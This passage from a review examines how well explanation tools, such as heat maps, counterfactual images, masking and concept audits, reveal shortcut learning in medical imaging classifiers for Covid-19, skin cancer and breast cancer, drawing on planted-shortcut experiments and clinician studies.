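DeGrave and colleagues describe the drop for Dataset I as the loss of half the model's predictive performance, meaning that its margin above 0.5 fell from 0.492 to 0.26. For Dataset II, that margin fell by about 60%, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem. The negative images still came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

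The team checked several other possible causes of the drop. Nine other network designs, including three that other groups had built for Covid-19, did no better. Differences in labelling could also have caused the drop, because X-rays in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test may have a normal X-ray. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, but the drop remained. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, though the team could not identify them from the AUCs.

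The team made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of Covid-19 would appear. Others highlighted places where radiologists do not routinely look for Covid-19, such as the left-right markers, arrows that journals had added to published images, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one positive image, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners.

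The team also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the markers and the brightness of the edges too. Because the generators learned from the data and not from the classifiers, their changes alone showed only which differences a classifier could have used. When the team ran the altered images through the classifiers, the predictions reliably switched to the other class.

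The most direct evidence came from swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's predicted probability of Covid-19 from about one in a million to just under 50%. It lowered the positive image's probability from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model still classified that image as positive. Pasting anything into an X-ray might change the output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's probability by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's probability by more.

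Shoulder position had a similar effect. Shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images, and moving them to the top corners of a negative image raised its score more than almost all random patches did. DeGrave reports that both experiments gave the same result on a random sample of X-rays, so the findings don't rest on a single pair of images that could be unusual.

### Shortcuts that survive external validation

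In this study, the external test revealed a problem, and the explanations suggested its cause. From the AUCs alone, a hospital could not have known whether to suspect the markers, the labels or the patients. It would still have needed the AUCs to measure the effect, because the saliency maps could not show whether the markers reduced the model's AUC by 1% or 25%.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. The markers reduced performance on the other data set because their styles differed there. But the patient's position, apart from the direction of the X-ray beam, and sex were related to Covid-19 in the same way in both data sets, with men more often positive. A model that used these features would keep part of its AUC at the new hospitals without detecting any disease. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts, and the team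 concluded that only a minority of the models' performance reflected real signs of Covid-19.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding about markers. The evidence for sex was that the same type of network, when retrained to identify a patient's sex, could do so very accurately, even on images from the other data set. This shows that sex was available as a shortcut. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that auditors often go wrong here, because a network's predictions may not rely on a concept that can be read out of it. The evidence for patient position is stronger, since moving the shoulders changed the output.

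Other shortcuts could survive in the same way if hospitals share the practice that creates them. DeGrave reviews earlier studies showing that models for collapsed lungs did rely on the chest tubes that Zech and colleagues mention. Those studies compared groups of patients and did not use an explanation tool. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds scanner manufacturers, surgical skin markings and subtle cues that people cannot see. A heat map might highlight the area that contains such a cue, but a radiologist would not be able to tell what the cue was.

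Finding a shortcut does not by itself fix the model. The Covid-19 team cropped the images to the central 75%, which cut out the markers, and retrained the models. Performance at the new hospitals did not improve, probably because the models switched to other shortcuts. The team had more success with better data. It built a third data set with positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period. This set had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, but a model trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 before.

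Several of the groups that built the original Covid-19 models had also published saliency maps, between one and three each, and reported no shortcuts. COVID-Net's developers, for example, showed maps for three images. When DeGrave and colleagues trained the same design on similar data, it had the same large gap in performance between data sets. A few reassuring saliency maps are therefore weak evidence. DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining a sample large enough to represent the whole population of images, and describe doing this rigorously as "highly labor intensive".

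### Five skin cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues show how much work a thorough audit can take. They examined five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three were academic models or reproductions of them: DeepDerm, ModelDerm and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. Developers of some other well-known models declined to share theirs.

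The team used counterfactual images rather than saliency maps, which are a poor fit for skin images because features such as colour and texture overlap or cover the whole picture. For each classifier, they trained a generator that took a photograph and produced two altered versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Training rewarded the generator for images that looked real, got the intended output from the classifier and could be turned back into something close to the original. An earlier version of the method sometimes changed features that had no effect on the classifier, so the team modified the training to discourage this.

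Two dermatologists first discarded images with visible flaws. They then examined the remaining pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had labeled malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed.

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers were more likely to predict melanoma when the lesion was darker, as a dermatologist would be. The one exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had never been trained on images of this type. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns and the number of colours in the lesion, as dermatologists do.

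Brown spots, hair, grooves and redness in the skin around the lesion also influenced some of the classifiers, though not always in the same direction. A pinker image made DeepDerm's prediction more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The dermatologists noticed that the pinkness often covered the whole image, which suggested that it came from the lighting or the camera's colour balance. The team checked this by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. The predictions moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested, by up to 0.17 for DeepDerm on a scale from 0 to 1.

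Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards melanoma, especially in the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the audit could not establish which the classifiers were using. Using either would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

The audit also included a conventional accuracy test on three image collections, only one of which was known to be independent of every classifier's training data. That collection contained 282 images from Stanford clinics with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it. The study does not show that background skin and colour balance caused the poor results. The Stanford collection also included more dark skin, more rare conditions and probably more difficult lesions than the others, and any of these could have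 lowered the results.

Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. This is another reason not to judge a classifier by how sensible its explanations look.

This method took far longer than making heat maps. The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier and type of image, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. Each dermatologist needed about 30 minutes to review 20 pairs of images, so the 960 pairs (192 photographs times five classifiers) took about 24 hours, not counting the time spent discarding flawed images. Grad-CAM heat maps would have taken an afternoon at most, but they would probably have missed most of these findings.

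Consumers could already download the two apps. When Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reported on the audit, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based AI model for dermatology, though some had clearance in Europe.

### A partly reassuring result for a breast cancer model

Explanation tools can also provide evidence in favour of a model. Mirai, an open-source model, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. It had done well in several external validations, but it was unclear whether it detected early signs of a tumour or more general features such as breast density.

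Ramwala (2025), in *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography*, tested this by hiding the place where the cancer was or would later appear. Ramwala applied the mask inside the network because painting over part of a mammogram would create an image unlike any in Mirai's training data. Mirai converts each view of the breast into a grid of values for 512 features and keeps only the highest value of each feature. Ramwala set the values for the chosen area to minus infinity, so the highest values had to come from elsewhere.

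The study used 212 mammograms from 68 women who developed breast cancer. The cancer was found on 68 of the mammograms, and the other 144 were taken earlier. A radiologist marked the site of the cancer and, as a control, the matching area of the other breast. Hiding the cancer site lowered the average predicted risk of 4.83% by 1.22 percentage points, while hiding the control area raised it by 0.06 points.

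| Mammograms that Mirai rated high-risk | Number | Became low-risk with the cancer site hidden | Became low-risk with the control area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93 | 27 (29.0%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Taken when the cancer was found | 48 | 16 (33.3%) | 0 |
| Taken earlier | 45 | 11 (24.4%) | 3 (6.7%) |

In 10 of the 11 earlier mammograms that became low-risk, the radiologist had seen no lesion. When radiologists looked again at the places where cancer later developed, they found subtle signs in six of the 10. They knew where to look, which makes such signs easier to find, but Mirai did appear to be responding to some tumours before doctors could recognise them.

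The other 66 high-risk mammograms stayed high-risk. In seven, all from women with dense breasts, no single area had much influence. In the remaining 59, the most influential area was on the cancer site in only 10 cases, elsewhere in the same breast in 35 and in the other breast in 14. Radiologists who reviewed the 49 cases away from the cancer site often found overlapping blood vessels or a sharp border between dense and fatty tissue. These might be real risk factors or might just resemble tumours, and Ramwala does not establish which. Every woman in the study developed cancer, so the study cannot show what drives high scores in women who remain healthy.

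Two other studies explain Mirai differently. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues built a simpler model that compares the left and right breasts. It came close to Mirai's performance, and they concluded that local differences between the breasts were key to Mirai's reasoning. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer* (2025) emphasises calcifications, small deposits of calcium. Among women with no cancer diagnosis in the first six months, a version of Mirai that used only 18 calcification features had a five-year AUC of 0.66, the same as the full model.

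These accounts may all be partly right, since a calcification in one breast is also a difference between the breasts. But two models can have the same AUC and use different features, so a simplified version that matches Mirai's AUC may still work differently from Mirai. Ramwala's masking experiment is more direct evidence because it changes what Mirai itself can use and measures the effect.

### Testing an explanation by editing the input

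The studies of Covid-19, skin cancer and Mirai follow much the same procedure:

1. An explanation tool, or a clinician's suspicion, suggests that the model depends on some feature.
2. Someone states this as a prediction about the model's output, such as "the score will rise if this image gets the marker from a positive one".
3. The analyst changes that feature, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again.
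4. The analyst makes comparable changes elsewhere, to find out how much any edit of that size affects the output.
5. The analyst repeats the test on a random sample of patients.

What *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) calls counterfactual testing depends on changing one feature while holding everything else constant, which is often the hardest part in practice. Software can shift an image's colours precisely, but DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without altering something else. As a result, they did not separately test most of the features that their dermatologists identified.

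*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a description in words of what the model does, which must predict the model's output on new images. In this view, a heat map is only a measurement. An explanation should also be open to criticism and hard to alter without losing its predictive power, and its credibility should not depend on who proposed it.

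One published model estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images of tissue. Its developers' analyses suggested that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raised the score, and that well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered it. Schirris and colleagues tested three of these claims by sliding the model's field of view across a slide so that a new feature gradually appeared. Every view shows real tissue rather than an artificial image, but moving the field of view also changes what else is in it.

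The score rose when fat cells mixed with tumour cells came into view, as the explanation predicted. It also rose when healthy glands or immune cells appeared, which contradicted the explanation. This happened often with glands, but the results for immune cells varied, and many areas containing them got low scores. The developers' explanation was therefore incomplete, at least for single patches of tissue.

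Schirris and colleagues also proposed a way to score an explanation as a whole. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model now well behind the best available, describe 132 patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used each description and a written explanation to predict whether the cancer model would give the patch a high or a low score. They measured these predictions by AUC, which is how often a high-scoring patch is ranked above a low-scoring one.

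| Explanation given to GPT-4o | AUC, all 132 patches | AUC, 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation from the developers' analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The absurd explanation did little better than chance and the reversed one did worse than chance, as they should. The detailed explanation did hardly better than the one-line version. With so few patches, the method could not distinguish between two reasonable explanations, and a low score might reflect GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue. The AUC measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output, not how well the model predicts patient outcomes.

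Someone still has to think of the feature to test, and AI agents are beginning to help with this. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method applied to a model that detects collapsed lungs. The method breaks the model's internal values into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate images with and without the condition. A language model then rates how likely each feature is to be spurious, without any information about which patients had chest drains. These ratings could save experts a lot of searching, but they still need testing.

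### Commercial products

A hospital can test a model by editing its input even if the vendor keeps the model's internal workings secret. DeGrave cites a test of a skin cancer model that already had European approval. Investigators marked the skin around lesions with the violet ink that surgeons use, rather than editing the images. They ran the model on the lesions before and after the marking and found that the ink influenced its output.

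Explanation audits of commercial products are less common than studies of research models. A recent evaluation of three vendors' mammography models, all cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, used only the models' scores. Ramwala ran the models on 18,317 mammograms from seven US registries and compared the scores with later cancer diagnoses and radiologists' assessments. All three models tended to give higher scores to women who developed cancer. They flagged some cancers that radiologists had missed, but they missed others and gave more false alarms than the radiologists did.

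The evaluation did not examine which parts of the mammograms produced the false alarms. Researchers could use the same computing set-up to score edited mammograms, for example with a marker removed or the contrast changed. This would take little more than running the models again, and would show whether the products depend on features like those in the Covid-19 X-rays. It would not show how often such checks miss faults, which researchers study by deliberately planting shortcuts in models.

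## How often do the tools miss a fault or report a false one?

An analyst who finds nothing wrong in a model's explanations cannot tell whether the model is sound or the tool has missed a fault. Researchers study this by building models with known faults. They plant a shortcut in one model's training images, leave it out of another's, and check whether the two models' explanations differ.

An accuracy test may miss such a fault if the test images come from the same source as the training images, because both contain the same shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) starts from this problem and compares explanation methods on medical images.

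The experiments below show which faults the tools tend to miss and how easily a heat map can suggest a fault that is not there. They do not give a miss rate that a hospital could apply to its own model.

### One faulty model and one sound one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In one version of the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images learns to use the tag.

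The team then measured how much each model depended on the signal:

1. Take images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the class in question.
2. Add the signal to each image and run the model again.
3. Calculate the share of images that the model now assigns to that class. This share is the spurious score.

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85. With 1,000 hand X-rays, that means adding the tag moved more than 850 into the pre-puberty class. A model counted as sound only if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

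These cut-offs select extreme cases, and tools that miss a planted shortcut this strong might do even worse on weaker ones. The Covid-19 model in the marker-swapping experiment, for instance, depended only partly on the marker, since it still classified its positive image as positive after the swap.

### Three measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

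They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three measures this way:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heat map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
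- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and sound models' heat maps of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because an analyst who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heat maps of images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound model then appears to use the signal too. In a variant, the team compared the sound model's heat map with the ideal map.

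The table shows the averages for bone age.

| Measure | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, tag, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

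All four methods highlighted the tag when the faulty model was using it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less clearly, when the sound model was ignoring it. On the dog photographs, the difference almost disappeared. Plain gradients scored 0.71 against the ideal map for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so a heat map centred on the tag gave almost no indication of whether the model relied on it.

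The blur was much harder to detect. Even on blurred images, the faulty model's heat maps had little in common with a map of the blurred area. How far the similarity dropped is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. But Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier research that also found feature attributions ineffective for artefacts that people cannot easily see.

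The cause-for-concern results are the hardest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert an analyst to an unknown tag. Yet three of the four values lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' heat maps did differ. An analyst might still miss the problem, because a hospital has no sound version of its model for comparison and an unfamiliar heat map may look reasonable. The published tables do not show how similar the heat maps of two sound models are when training starts from different random weights, which would help in interpreting these values.

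None of these numbers is a detection rate. A known-signal value of 0.65 means that, on average, the heat maps look moderately like a picture of the hospital tag, not that the method finds 65% of tags. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to apply a fixed rule for declaring a model faulty to many faulty and sound models, then count how often the rule was right.

### Concepts and training cases

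Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures whether a concept the analyst chooses raises a model's score. For bone age, the clinical concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. They used a statistical test to compare the faulty and sound models' results.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them as concepts, but it struggled with the blur even then. When the team tested only the clinical concepts, it found no significant difference between the models, so those results would not have led an analyst to suspect a tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

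Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. When the team started with a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training cases were tagged for the faulty model than for the sound one. To find the fault this way, an analyst would have to pick a tagged image and then notice what the top cases had in common. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top cases in the same class as the new image. That share was higher for the faulty models because the tag and the class went together, so an analyst relying on this check would have trusted a faulty model more than a sound one.

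Software can propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. The team tried several segmentation programs on the altered images. The programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a model

The same paper includes an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They assessed models that identify dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw one of three types of explanation, and others saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

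| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning to look for a shortcut. When warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2, while people who used heat maps still did not.

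Among participants who had received no warning, explanations reduced willingness to recommend the faulty model. The median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. However, a rating in the middle of the scale would not keep the model out of use. Training-point ranking also produced a median of 3 for the sound model, so it seems to have made people more cautious about both models.

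The experiment used dog photographs and people with widely varying technical experience. Radiologists would know that a hospital tag on an X-ray is irrelevant to bone age, so they might react more strongly to a heat map that highlights one. That knowledge would not help them with a blur they could not see.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion that explanations fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. They first criticise the similarity measures. In a simple task with hearts and ovals, they made perfect heat maps of a planted stripe and compared them with heat maps of random noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965, so the measure gives little guidance about explanations of intermediate quality.

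Their alternative comes closer to a detection rate. It replaces the human analyst with a second piece of software:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted shortcut and 100 that do not.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty model.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

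Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of computer-generated shapes. The ranges in the table cover these three shortcuts.

| Type of explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps from integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point ranking | 80–89% | 68–87% |
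| Concepts extracted from the network's internal values | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier did better than chance even on images that belonged to a different class and did not contain the shortcut. On the 3D shapes, it classified at least 98% of the heat maps of such images correctly, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in them that a person could have used. The planted shortcut had changed how the network processed unrelated images in a way that software could detect.

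This is good evidence that the explanations contain more information than people get from them, but a hospital could not yet use the method. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, using 140 models already known to be faulty or sound, whereas a hospital has one model and does not know which shortcut to look for. A developer could perhaps train detectors for common shortcuts such as tags and chest tubes, but clinical images vary far more than drawings of simple shapes.

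### Heat maps that follow the image

The false alarms may have a simple explanation. Many heat maps highlight whatever stands out in an image, regardless of what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained three groups of models:

- For the first group, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
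- For the second group, it appeared on half of each, so it was no clue at all.
- The third group never saw a watermark in training.

The first group learned the shortcut. Its AUC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same pattern to 0.79 on images where cats and dogs had the watermark equally often. The second group's AUC stayed at about 0.89 whether or not the test images had watermarks.

Clark and colleagues then used five feature attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to explain all the models' outputs for the same test images. In all three groups, the area of a watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the model had learned the watermark as a clue, rather than seen it equally often on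 cats and dogs, explained only 2% to 3%. The heat maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model.

The second group might have used the watermark legitimately. A model can process a watermark to subtract it from the image of the animal, and a heat map that highlights the watermark would then be faithful. But whether or not the heat map is faithful, an analyst who takes the highlighted watermark for a shortcut would reject a sound model.

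This finding weakens the heat-map evidence from the Covid-19 X-rays. Left-right markers are bright and have sharp edges, so some heat maps might have highlighted them even if the model had ignored them. The marker-swapping experiment does not have this problem because it measured how the model's output changed.

### Randomisation checks and disagreement between methods

A quick check for this weakness is to replace some of the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned in those layers. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies in which a family of methods that modify the backward pass failed this check. Guided backpropagation also modifies the backward pass, which may be why its heat maps for the faulty and sound bone-age models were so similar, at 0.75. It also had the highest known-signal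 value, so a tool that seems best at highlighting a tag can still be poor at showing whether the model uses it.

The check requires access to the model's weights but not to patient outcomes. A method that passes depends on the weights in some way but can still point to the wrong feature.

Comparing several explanation methods is another common precaution, but Clark and colleagues found that the methods could give conflicting results for reasons unrelated to how the model made its predictions. They reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, which left the information in the pictures unchanged, and newly trained models were about as accurate as before. Two of the five methods still gave the watermark extra importance, while the version of SHAP and one other method now gave it less than average. The results from integrated gradients depended on how the model had been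 trained.

Agreement between methods is not strong evidence either. With the original colour coding, all five methods highlighted the watermark, even for models that had never learned to use it as a clue. If several methods tend to highlight bright objects, adding another such method does not provide independent evidence.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Another test of heat maps is whether they highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others independently did the same to show how well humans agree with it.

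The study used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is the share of images in which the most important point lies inside the reference outline. An image can count as a hit even if the outline drawn for it is rough.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network design was generally the best combination tested. Its overlap was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). These figures come only from X-rays in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so classification mistakes did not lower its overlap or hit rate.

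The results varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. It generally had more trouble with small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a method that divides the image into a coarse grid. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', and it also beat them on collapsed lung tissue. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* leaves out these exceptions when it describes the heat maps as consistently worse than radiologists. However, Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

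A model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its heat maps. The model detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the point its heat map marked as most important lay on the device in only 35.7% of the X-rays. Across all ten findings, the heat maps tended to match the reference better when the model was more confident, but the correlation was modest, at 0.285.

Saporta and colleagues' benchmark compares heat maps with radiologists' outlines, which show where the disease is but not what the model used. When a heat map was in the wrong place, they therefore could not tell which of three causes applied. The model may rely on something other than the disease, and the heat map may correctly show this. The model may use the right area while the tool highlights the wrong one, in which case a hospital could reject a good model. Or the model and the tool may both be at fault. Planted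 shortcuts avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know what the model depends on.

The reverse mistake is also possible, since an unfaithful heat map can match the radiologists' outlines and provide false reassurance.

Saporta and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. But many large vendors of chest X-ray software use such methods to show where a finding is.

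### Automated audits

*RoentMod* (2025), a paper about finding shortcuts with edited chest X-rays, notes that reviewing heat maps by eye takes a lot of expert time. Several research groups have therefore tried to automate the search. Their methods examine hundreds or thousands of images together and calculate how strongly a model depends on a suspected feature.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the audited model with two others. One learns to predict a patient characteristic, such as sex, from the same kind of image. The other learns the original medical task from data in which that characteristic is balanced. The software divides each model's heat maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then checks whether the same regions rank highly for the audited model and the model that predicts the characteristic,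 after removing any similarity that the balanced model explains.

The test used chest X-rays with a planted relationship between sex and fluid around the lungs. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with fluid, 4,975 showed men without it, and only 50 showed the reverse. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would be perfect agreement) was at least 0.90 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

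A simpler audit, which tests whether another program can predict a patient's sex from the network's internal values, would have missed the difference. For the first network design, the AUC was 0.92 for the model with the shortcut and 0.91 for the balanced one, so both encoded sex almost equally well.

The method averages over the whole data set, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address this by sorting images into groups with similar patterns. They applied the new version to chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin images and two collections of ordinary photographs. Some groups had much higher error rates than others, which can help an auditor decide which images to inspect first.

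*ICON decomposition* describes an audit of a network's internal values. The auditor lists concepts, and the software calculates how much of the variation in these internal values each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. To test the audit, the team added a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images used to train ten skin cancer models. The lens's share of the total importance of all concepts in the models' final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

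The same team tested for false alarms by auditing a model that had never seen the lens in training. They used nine sets of images in which the lens and melanoma occurred together increasingly often. The new method gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in every set. A conventional linear probe gave it up to 12%, and scores based on concept activation vectors, which TCAV also uses, stayed high. TCAV may therefore be more prone to false alarms than the bone-age experiment suggested, at least when the suspected feature and the diagnosis occur together in the audit images.

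An auditor using these methods still has to suspect something first. The audits by Achara and colleagues require the auditor to name a characteristic, know it for every patient and train two comparison models. The concept-based audit requires a list of concepts, and labels for a few hundred images. It also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder might point to a shortcut missing from the list, but it might also reflect a real sign of disease, or a concept that the network represents in too complicated a way for the method to measure.

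Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, comes closer to an open-ended search. It groups similar heat maps without a list of suspected features, and a person then examines the groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested it under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, with little data and a very strong shortcut. They found that it struggled when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

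All these experiments also assume that nobody is trying to hide the fault. Researchers have shown that a developer can build a model whose explanations mislead an auditor.

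## Can clinicians catch a model's errors from its explanations?

A hospital might accept a model with limited validation because clinicians see its reasons for each patient and can overrule it. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* makes the related argument that it is critical for doctors in low- and middle-income countries to be able to interpret the AI's output, because they often lack the data to confirm a diagnosis.

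Clinicians can catch a model's errors from its explanation only if the explanation reflects what the model used. They also have to look at the explanation, recognise that something is wrong and make a better decision than the model did. People assessing models with planted shortcuts often failed to reject those models, even after a warning, and a clinician on a ward has less time and is thinking about the patient. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without explanations, and comparing their accuracy.

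### Heat maps from biased models

Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

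Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density.

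| Model | Explanation | Change from baseline accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the model was biased, clinicians with heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but even a benefit of 7.2 points, the top of that range, would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI.

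The heat maps did show the warning sign that the safeguard relies on. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the patient did not have pneumonia, and the heat map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, which correctly indicated a fault. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

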